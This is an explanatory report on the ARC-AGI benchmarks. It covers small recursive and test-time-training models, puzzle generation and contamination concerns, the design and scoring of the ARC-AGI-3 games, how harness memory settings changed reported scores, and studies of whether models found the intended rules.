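The Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler design with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a version that solved 40% of the public evaluation tasks. When they replaced each puzzle's identification code with a blank or random one, the model solved none. They suggest that the code acts as a key to a stored program for each puzzle, though they did not look inside the network to confirm this. Without voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, the score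 fell to 29%. The repeated passes that give the model its name made little difference at test time, since it reached almost its full score after the first.

The codes also make "7 million parameters" misleading. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) counted about 448 million numbers that the model stores for the altered copies of the puzzles, more than 60 times as many as in the network itself.

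CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, comes closest to learning from a single puzzle. It starts each puzzle with an untrained network of 76,000 parameters and adjusts it for about 20 minutes to find the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle's grids. For the falling-cells puzzle, giving the inputs and the rule that cells fall takes less space than listing every cell of every output. A network that has found this shorter description can also produce the missing output, because the same rule applies to it. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% in ARC-AGI-2.

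In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the hobbyist mvakde trained a small transformer on all the tasks together, and it scored 44%. Trained on each task separately, it scored 20%, the same as CompressARC. This suggests that more than half of the score depended on what the puzzles have in common, which is knowledge of the domain, even though the system learned it from only about a thousand puzzles.

In September 2026, a larger network of this type reached 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a score previously achieved by expensive reasoning models. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that trained and answered all the public evaluation tasks in a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Cognizant's researchers gave each cell its row and column as coordinates, so the network did not have to infer the shape of the grid from a string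 of symbols. They also trained it to predict four cells or symbols ahead instead of one, which raised the score from about 70% to 76%. Simple checks removed impossible answers, such as those of the wrong size. On ARC-AGI-2, the same approach reached about 17%, or 22% when the researchers combined the answers of eight such networks.

Zhao and colleagues did better with a system called CHARM, which solved 84% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 46.7% of those of ARC-AGI-2. For each of the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, they had an AI coding agent write a program that generates synthetic examples of the same rule. They did not generate examples for the evaluation tasks. In a shorter training run, adding the synthetic examples raised the score on the evaluation tasks from 18.6% to 37.2%. More practice on known rules evidently made unseen rules much easier, as one would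 expect if the system is learning the domain.

| System | Parameters in the network | ARC-AGI-1, public | ARC-AGI-2, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 (for each puzzle) | 20% | 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 41% | 5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | 76% | 17% |
| CHARM | 14 million | 84% | 46.7% |

These scores are all from public tasks, so they are not comparable with the competition results. The networks were not trained on solutions from the web, but their developers could try many designs and keep the ones that scored best on those tasks. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, for example, scored 41% on the public tasks but only 32% on the semi-private ones, though ARC Prize attributes at least part of the drop to differences in difficulty.

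### Generated puzzles in the training of large models

AI companies can generate far more puzzles than any of these teams, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could undermine the benchmark. A company asks a model to invent grid puzzles and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After enough rounds, the company has millions of puzzles. Almost any hidden task will resemble some of them, so the model would have little left to work out during the test.

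ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with leading reasoning models. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as digits with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. But in its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those digits. Even if the prompt had asked for colours, picking two different ones at random from the ten would have matched both digits only 1 time in 90.

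This is good evidence that Gemini 3 recognized the format and that its training data included ARC material. It doesn't show that Google generated puzzles in bulk, because the model could have learned the public colour code from web pages and code that discuss the benchmark. It also doesn't show that the model had seen any hidden task, or that it would have failed without its knowledge of ARC. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the exposure was accidental or intentional, or how much it raised the score. Companies have also trained on ARC tasks openly, as OpenAI did with o3-preview.

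Generating millions of puzzles doesn't guarantee good coverage of the domain. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) compares about 96,000 generated puzzles with the real tasks of ARC-AGI-2. When the output is smaller than the input, it is a piece cut from the input in 23.7% of the real training tasks but only 0.1% of the generated puzzles, because the generator's quality checks reject tasks that cropping can solve. The generated puzzles with a colour key always put it in a strip of ten cells at the border, while the real tasks present their keys in a new form every time. A model could practise on all the generated puzzles and still meet unfamiliar kinds of puzzle in the test. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies' own puzzles are more varied.

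Another way to look for overfitting is to give the models new puzzles by different authors. For *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) wrote 50 such puzzles and tested five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge which examples followed it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to a possible input. The models passed all five tests on 21% to 58% of the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, but on only 1% to 8% of the new puzzles.

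Either familiarity with the old tasks or harder puzzles could explain a drop like this. Beger and colleagues think their puzzles are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, but only two or three team members tried each one. Requiring a system to pass all five tests also magnifies any difference. If the tests were independent, a fall from 85% to 50% on each would cut the combined score from 44% to 3%.

mvakde draws a stronger conclusion from the scores of large models, namely that they have learned to solve ARC puzzles and not to reason in general. If training had given them general reasoning, the argument goes, a model that was good at ARC-AGI-1 would also have been good at ARC-AGI-2. That doesn't quite follow. ARC-AGI-2 has longer and more complicated rules, and someone who reasons well about simple problems can still fail at complicated ones.

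### Does learning during the test count as acquiring a skill?

Chollet defines intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. By that definition, a network that learns a new rule from three demonstrations during the test seems to be doing what the benchmark requires. ARC Prize describes the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's training similarly, as writing a program for the task into the network's weights. mvakde also rejects the complaint that such systems "train on the test", since they never see the test answers and every solver receives the demonstrations.

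The reply works best for CompressARC, which learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone, although its makers built some knowledge of grids into the network. It works less well for NVARC or CHARM. Chollet's measure divides by priors and experience, and a large stock of generated puzzles provides a lot of relevant experience. The knowledge that a rule still holds when the grid is recoloured is a prior that people supplied. mvakde agrees and regards both synthetic data and altered copies of puzzles as a kind of cheating.

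It is also unclear how broad the acquired skill is. Zhao and colleagues tested this on grid puzzles by training CHARM on ARC-AGI-1, freezing the network, and letting it store only a small set of new numbers for each puzzle. It solved 44% of 233 unseen training tasks from ARC-AGI-2 but only 12% of 114 evaluation tasks, so it could learn new rules, but mostly the easier ones.

Icecuber's operations are useless outside the grid puzzles, but the idea of searching for a short program does transfer. Case and Danger built a second version of AlexNot that recovers known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business.

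Having a language model propose answers and a computer check them is the easiest method to apply to other problems, because language models know something about most subjects. Chollet and colleagues mention that the physicist Steve Hsu used this method to obtain a new result in quantum physics. But it needs a reliable check, and most problems don't come with demonstrations that a program can run. Software tailored to one task may not transfer at all. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

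Test-time training could in principle work on any task with examples, but the altered copies can be hard to make. Swapping red and blue throughout a puzzle preserves its rule, while swapping "buyer" and "seller" in one clause of a contract changes what the contract means. The competition results show only that the method works on grids, where people know which changes preserve the rule.

The small networks' designs also work on Sudoku and mazes, but developers have to train a separate network for each type of puzzle. Zhao and colleagues tested theirs on cellular automata, grids in which every cell changes at each step according to its neighbours. They trained the network on 1,500 rules, each for a fixed number of steps, such as two. On those combinations it predicted the final grid 59% of the time. When they tested the same rules with a different number of steps, it succeeded less than 4%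 of the time. Someone who understood a rule well enough to apply it for two steps could apply it for four by repeating the process.

Large reasoning models do much better on this kind of test. In 2025, they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem in a leading university programming contest. Practice on generated grids can't explain those results, even if it explains part of the models' ARC scores. ARC Prize thinks the models reason well only in fields where they have plenty of background knowledge and where a computer can check the answers during training, but those fields include far more than coloured grids. CHARM cannot read English, yet it scored 84% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, slightly above the 82.8% that o3-preview scored with six samples.

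## How does ARC-AGI-3 work, and why can one model get very different scores?

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees all the evidence at the start, and developers can prepare a system for puzzles of that kind. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning.

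The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% at launch to 100% by November. On one day in September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the software around the model.

### The games

A player sees a frame, which is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell, and each game uses only some of them. After every action the player gets a new frame, or several in a row if something moves across the screen. Nothing happens between actions, so a player loses nothing by stopping to think.

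Here is an invented game, simpler than the real ones. The frame shows a blue L-shape in one corner, the grey outline of an L in another, and some black walls. The first key slides the blue shape right until it hits a wall, and the second rotates it a quarter turn. After some trial and error, the player gets the shape onto the outline and a new level appears, the first sign that this was the goal. In level 2, a yellow strip runs across the grid and mirrors the shape whenever it crosses. In level 3, the outline is a mirrored L lying on its side, so the player has to use both the strip and the rotation key.

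If the player spends six actions finding out what the keys do and four moving the shape to its goal, all ten count towards the score. Someone who already knew the game would need only four, so the score depends on both how many actions a player needs to learn the game and how well they carry out a plan.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, real games have at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers avoid games that have a single mechanic and just get bigger. Games may rely on Core Knowledge, including simple physics such as gravity, but not on letters, numbers, pictures of keys or the convention that green means "go". ARC Prize publicly identifies each game only by a four-character code, such as ls20, and keeps its nickname private because the nickname might give away the goal.

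ARC Prize also wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. In practice, it considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needs a 200-line solution, but a single 180-line program solves both, the games are too similar.

Other checks guard against winning by luck. A program pressed random keys up to a million times, and ARC Prize rejected games in which it got past any level after the tutorial. ARC Prize generally limited random play to a success rate of 1 in 10,000, though tutorial levels can be easier. On the first level of ls20, a random player wins once in 355 tries.

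The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The secret grid puzzles were meant to resemble the public ones, but ARC Prize deliberately made the secret games harder than the public games, with a wider range of mechanics and little overlap. Practice on the public games should therefore help less, and scores on the public and semi-private games are not comparable.

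### From actions to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. It compares the number of actions that a system needed on each level with the number that a person needed:

> level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with the ratio capped at 1
>
> game score = (1 × level 1 + 2 × level 2 + … + *n* × level *n*) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

The benchmark score is the average over all games. A level the system doesn't finish scores zero. Reasoning, tool calls and anything else that leaves the game unchanged don't count as actions.

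Take a game with five levels, in which an agent clears the first four and gets stuck on the last:

| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 30 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 3.25 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 3.25 ÷ 15, or about 22%. It cleared 80% of the levels, but the weights alone would lower its score to 67%, because the uncleared last level counts for a third of the game. Including efficiency without squaring it would give 37%, and squaring it reduces the score to 22%. So an agent can get an RHAE of 22% by playing most of a game correctly but inefficiently, or by playing a few games perfectly and failing the rest.

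Critics objected to this formula when the benchmark came out. Chollet replied on Hacker News that it is meant to discount brute force and give harder levels more weight than the tutorials. He also pointed out that it follows a standard robotics measure, which scores a robot's success by how direct a path it took.

ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times as many actions on a level as people need, because a full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A system that clears a level just before the cutoff gets about 4% for it. ARC Prize gives the example of an agent that earns 1% by taking 100 actions where a person needs 10, but this couldn't happen on its leaderboard because the agent would be stopped at 50 actions.

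The March version of the paper defined "human actions", the baseline for each level, as the number taken by the second-best tester. An April revision changed this to the upper median, roughly the number taken by the tester in the middle of the field. If the second-best tester needed 10 actions and the middle one 14, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 25% under the March baseline and 49% under the April one. The revision doubled Claude Opus 4.6's launch score from 0.25% to 0.50%, above the 0.37% that had put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in March.

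The April version also gives extra credit to systems that do better than the baseline, but its text and formula are inconsistent. The text allows a level score of up to 115%, while the formula caps the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. An agent that needed 20 actions on a level with a baseline of 23 would therefore score either 115% or 132%. Either way, the surplus could offset an inefficient level elsewhere in the same game, although the score for the whole game is also capped. The March formula gave no such credit. This difference matters for models that beat most people, but not for models that score near zero.

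### How well people do

ARC Prize reports that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. As with ARC-AGI-2, this figure reflects how it selected the games. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished the first time they encountered them. Six or more people finished many of the games, but as with the grid puzzles, a few very hard ones may have met the two-person threshold by luck.

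The testers were 486 people in San Francisco, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A typical attempt took seven or eight minutes. Pay and session length were similar to those for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed from game to game looking for easy ones, which probably raises the human results a little. Chollet's comments on Hacker News suggest that the testers were not an elite group, since many were unemployed or under-employed.

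OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in showing that people fall well short of 100%, but the figure is plausible. A player who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would score 48%. A faster player who gave up on some of the last levels, which carry the most weight, could get the same score.

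ARC Prize's data suggest that testers often gave up. Its logs of the public games contain 1,614 completed levels from 340 sessions. If each session is one attempt at one game, testers completed fewer than five levels per attempt on average. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game. He also cites a human baseline of 95.4 for the same set, twice OpenAI's figure. If OpenAI's estimate is roughly right, the average tester can't have scored 95.4. That score may describe a composite player who performs at the baseline on every level, including levels that many real testers never reached.

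A model that scores 60% on the semi-private games has therefore probably done better than the average person, although those games are harder and OpenAI's estimate doesn't cover them.

### From below 1% to the top of the scale

At launch, the leading models made almost no progress in the games. In a five-level game, a model that completes only the tutorial level, as efficiently as a person, scores 1/15, or 6.7%. If it did this in three of 55 games and scored zero in the rest, its average would be about 0.37%.

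The next generation did no better, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported. Then scores rose fast:

| Model | Semi-private games | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Original instructions |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Original instructions |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Revised instructions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Revised instructions |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Revised instructions |
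| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

ARC Prize changed the instructions when it tested Opus 4.8. The original instructions told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would still be there on the next turn. A model could leave itself notes in the reply, but had to think of doing so. The new instructions explicitly invited such notes. ARC Prize explained in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a series of posts, that it would not retest the six earlier models because this would cost about $40,000. Some of the improvement from 0.43% to 1.5% may therefore come from the new wording, but the later jumps are far too large to be explained this way.

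ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, also beat five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize only had time to test it on ARC-AGI-3 at high reasoning effort, not the maximum, so its score of 30.2% may understate its ability. According to The Decoder, the testers saw new behavior from Opus 5, which translated the games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. For example, if a game has a mirror along column 6, a shape in column *x* has its reflection in column 12 − *x*. With that equation, the model can work out where a shape will land without using an action to find out.

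Astra took this further. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt describes how the model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than a person.

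The 62.7% run cost about $26,000, or $475 per game, and the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or $342 per game. A human tester who got through nine games in a session cost ARC Prize about $20 per game, including the bonus. Both runs also far exceeded the $10,000 that ARC Prize had earlier treated as its limit for a test.

### OpenAI's two settings

Five days after Opus 5 took the record, OpenAI published an explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's score of only 7.8%. OpenAI was surprised that the model did so badly at simple puzzle games, because it had beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics. After looking at the logs, OpenAI blamed the harness, particularly two ways it handled the model's memory.

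First, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. On its next turn, Sol could see only its past moves and the short notes it had written beside them, so it had to work out the game again each time. For example, it might reason for several minutes, guess that the yellow strip mirrors the shape, and slide the shape across to check. It would then see the result but not what the move was meant to test, unless it had put that in the note.

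Second, once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 frames. In a long game, the model would no longer see the first levels, where it had learned the rules, when it reached the levels that combined them.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarizes an overlong conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

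The fair comparison is between Sol's 13.3% and 38.3% on the public games, because only the harness changed. The Decoder reported the result as a claim that Sol beats Opus 5, but Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the semi-private games, which are harder. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, a ratio of 1.7. If the same ratio held with the two settings switched on, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, well above 7.8% but still behind Opus 5. This is only a rough guess, because the ratio may not stay the same.

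ARC Prize replied that it tests all models in a standard way, without provider-specific settings, so that the comparison is fair. The Decoder raises the possibility that ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If so, the test conditions were unequal, and some of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 came from the interfaces.

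### One model, two harnesses

By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines them briefly. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had proposed. ARC Prize tested Astra under both, with different amounts of reasoning effort (costs are rounded):

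| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Under the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on reasoning effort. Runs with more effort cost less, because a model that reasons more before each move needs fewer moves, and each move requires another model call. With the adapter, effort hardly affects the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result under the Standard harness.

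In that last result, most of the gain presumably came from keeping an orderly record of the game, because a model that does little private reasoning has little of it to preserve. Sol may have been different. OpenAI added the two settings one after the other and saw Sol learn better as soon as it kept its reasoning, but published a score only for both together.

The adapter also made Astra more efficient. In the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort setting under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter.

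Press reports compared Astra's 99.9%, scored with memory switched on, with Sol's 7.8%, scored under the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage repeated the comparison without mentioning the harness. Under the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With memory switched on, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. Astra was therefore much better under either condition. TNW's headline is right that the harness produced Astra's last 37 points, but Sol's 38.3% with similar settings shows that a model must be very capable to make use of it.

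### Is memory part of the model?

The best argument for OpenAI's position is that people playing one of these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and nobody would call that outside help. A test that erased a player's thoughts after every move, leaving only a short note, would be a strange test of how people learn. If the score is supposed to compare a system with a person who is new to the game, the system should be allowed to remember the game too.

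ARC Prize's own rules support the same conclusion. In March it promised to test systems "served behind a general-purpose API", meaning the ordinary interface that a company sells to everyone. It gave the models no tools but accepted that they might use their own behind that interface. It also predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would move behind the API, as chain of thought had when it went from a technique that outsiders wrapped around GPT-3 to a part of o1. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the conversation fit ARC Prize's description because they are general features that OpenAI did not design for grid games.

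The Standard harness still has merit because it tests a real skill, deciding for oneself what is worth writing down, and tests every model the same way. With an adapter, comparing two companies' models also means comparing their memory systems. ARC Prize documents both methods in its open-source testing code, so the complaint reported by Live Science, that the adapter is proprietary and out of reach for rival developers, seems overstated. A better complaint is that outsiders can't inspect all the reasoning an adapter carries forward, whereas they can read the notes a model keeps under the Standard harness.

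The source of the remembered information matters more. A record of the current game contains only what the model has seen and worked out since the game began, but some harnesses contain much more.

At one extreme, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. Other harnesses contain strategies that people wrote after studying the public games. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using three of those games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One of them, from Duke University, lets the model write Python code to search its own record of past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of tr87 and 0% on bp35. Without a harness, it scored 0% on both.

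ARC Prize concludes that a harness that works on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example doesn't quite fit, because tr87 is not among the three games that the builders had. If tr87 was new to them, the harness worked very well on one new game and not at all on another. The 97.1% score does support ARC Prize's other conclusion, that Opus 4.6 could read the frames well enough, since a model that couldn't make out the grid wouldn't score that high. The Duke harness largely gave the model access to the past, which is close to what OpenAI's two settings provide.

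Several companies have since reported nearly perfect scores using their own harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5. Its harness keeps the history of the game in a log outside the conversation, and the model looks up the parts it needs. The company cites research in which this method used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two more specialized harnesses, WorldModeler and Schema, with similar scores. ARC Prize lists self-reported scores like these on a separate community leaderboard, does not normally verify them, and warns against treating them as evidence of progress towards AGI.

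The clearest case of outside help comes from Agno, another maker of agent software. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 after it received notes that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. The smaller model improved because the notes explained the games, not because it had become better at working out unfamiliar ones. Bedi reports a perfect 100 for GPT-5.6 on the public games, but Agno labels that run "warm", which suggests that the model also started with notes, from earlier play. Sharing notes is useful for a business that wants cheap models to handle routine work, but the resulting scores mean little on ARC-AGI-3, because RHAE is supposed to measure how well a model plays games it is seeing for the first time.

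Memory of the current game can reasonably be counted as part of the player, whether it is kept in the model's reasoning, a summary or a log, but knowledge of the game from before the first move cannot. On that reading, Astra's 99.9% is the better measure of what the system can do with an unfamiliar game, and its 62.7% is the better measure of how well the model manages when it has to keep its own notes. Neither score should be compared with one from the other harness.

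### Practice on similar games

A company could also put knowledge of such games into the model's weights. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and gives training on large numbers of lookalike games as an example. It wants its official leaderboard to discount the resulting gains "to the extent possible". ARC Prize can refuse to run a harness that contains strategies for the games, but that doesn't help here because it can't see what a company trained on.

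Scores rose from 1.5% for Opus 4.8 to 30.2% for Opus 5. ARC Prize credits the jump to stronger logical reasoning. The reflection equations are consistent with that explanation, but a model could also have produced them after practising on hundreds of games with mirrors.

Making such games is harder than generating grid puzzles. ARC Prize employed a small studio and found that thinking of new ideas was often harder than programming them. Its novelty test would reject most of what an automatic generator produces. But a training set doesn't have to pass that test, and the games otherwise suit reinforcement learning very well. They run at a thousand frames per second and signal exactly when a player finishes a level, so a computer can check success without human judgement.

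The secret games offer some protection because they use mechanics that the public ones don't. But their designers follow published rules: the games require only Core Knowledge, have a handful of controls and levels that build on each other, and contain nothing that moves on its own between turns. A company that trained its models on enough such games would prepare them for some of what the secret games test. Testing the same models with the same harness on private games from other designers, who use different conventions, would show how much of the gain is specific to this format. A model that had learned to explore unfamiliar games in general should improve on both sets.

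### After Astra

The other leading companies caught up within about ten weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. These scores probably come from the Provider Adapter, in which case they should be compared with Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%. The benchmark was at first too hard to distinguish the leading models, and less than eight months later it was too easy.

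It still separates the others, and more sharply than the grid puzzles do:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small trails Gemini 4 Argon by ten points on ARC-AGI-2 and by 95 on ARC-AGI-3. The scoring formula explains part of the larger gap, because squaring efficiency and giving later levels more weight push a middling player's score towards zero. The harness may also contribute, if ARC Prize ran the smaller models under the Standard one. But a model can evidently be good at inferring a rule from examples and still be nearly unable to find the examples for itself.

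ARC Prize's yearly competition tests how far small, open systems can get. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $850,000 in 2026, including $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%. A program called StochasticGoose won a trial run on three hidden games in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58%. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the frame, and tried those. The runner-up, which scored 6.71%, mapped the states it had visited. Both programs explored as much as they could to find a win by chance, the behaviour RHAE is meant to penalize.

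By June 2026, the leading entries had moved to language models that run on the competition's own machines. ARC Prize (2026) describes the three that won its first milestone prize. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, came first with an agent built on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The agent stores the frame in Python variables and runs code to examine it before acting. The team found that the model did worse with hand-made tools, and credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see the frame as an image. The second- and third-place entries showed pictures of the frame to Google's Gemma 4 31B and asked for the next action. The third-place entrant had built a system to propose several actions and choose between them, but the best run had all of it switched off. He also found that scores on the public games did not predict leaderboard rank well.

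## Do the scores measure fluid reasoning?

By late 2026 the best models scored near the maximum on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The scores alone don't show whether the models used fluid reasoning, which is a question of construct validity. Other evidence includes how the models solve the puzzles and whether their mistakes come from poor reasoning or from misreading the grid. Psychologists also check which other tests a score correlates with, and several researchers have done this for language models.

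### Did the model find the intended rule?

ARC Prize scores only the final grid, so a solver can get the right answer from the wrong rule. Suppose each demonstration removes the tallest tower, and it happens to be red every time. "Remove the tallest tower" and "remove the red tower" both fit the demonstrations. If the tallest tower in the test input is also red, both rules give the right answer, and nobody can tell from the grid which one the solver used.

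Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, tried to expose such shortcuts by testing each concept with many different puzzles. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "center" and "same and different", and wrote ten simple puzzles for each, with three test inputs per puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects that share a shape. In another, it must keep only the lines that share a direction, and in a third, it must compare the two halves of the grid and copy both if they match. A solver may have used a trick to get one of these right, but a trick that works on all of them would have to be very close to the concept.

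*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, a follow-up also published in 2023, reports overall scores of 91% for people, 52% for icecuber and 25% for GPT-4. Solvers had three attempts at each test input. Moskvichev and colleagues had left out 67 of their 482 participants, who gave nonsensical explanations or failed very easy puzzles, so the human score describes people who were trying.

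Solving several variants of a task is still only indirect evidence of which rule a model used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 ConceptARC test inputs to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to state its rule along with its answer. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or one that didn't fit them. They compared the models' rules with the explanations that people had written in the 2023 study.

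In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the demonstrations only by accident, because the digits are arbitrary labels. The rule from o3, to remove all the smallest objects, didn't fit every demonstration. In another puzzle, about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour whose cells were most thinly spread. This gave the right answer for every test input, but it would fail if the bottom shape were densely filled.

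When the models received the grids as text and could run Python code, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini relied on an unintended or wrong rule. The share was 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

The gap between people and models may be smaller than these figures suggest. People relied on shortcuts for 7% of their right answers, but another 19% had no explanation or one too unclear to judge. Leaving those answers out raises the share to 9%, and if all of those answers relied on shortcuts, it would be 26%, about the same as for o3. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models read digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might take the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this.

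Their percentages also make it possible to work out how often each model found the intended rule, whether or not it then produced the right grid:

| Solver and format | Right grid | Right grid, intended rule | Wrong grid, intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 55% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 44% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 44% | 13% |
| o3, images | 29% | 20% | 20% |
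| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| People, images | 73% | at least 54% | unknown |

On text, o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule for about 57% of the test inputs, although o3 scored 21 points higher. Most of o3's lead came from right answers it reached using other rules, and from Claude's errors in applying a rule it had found. Claude also lost a few points only because of formatting. So the scores correctly ranked the two models by how well they solved the puzzles, but not by how often they understood the intended rule.

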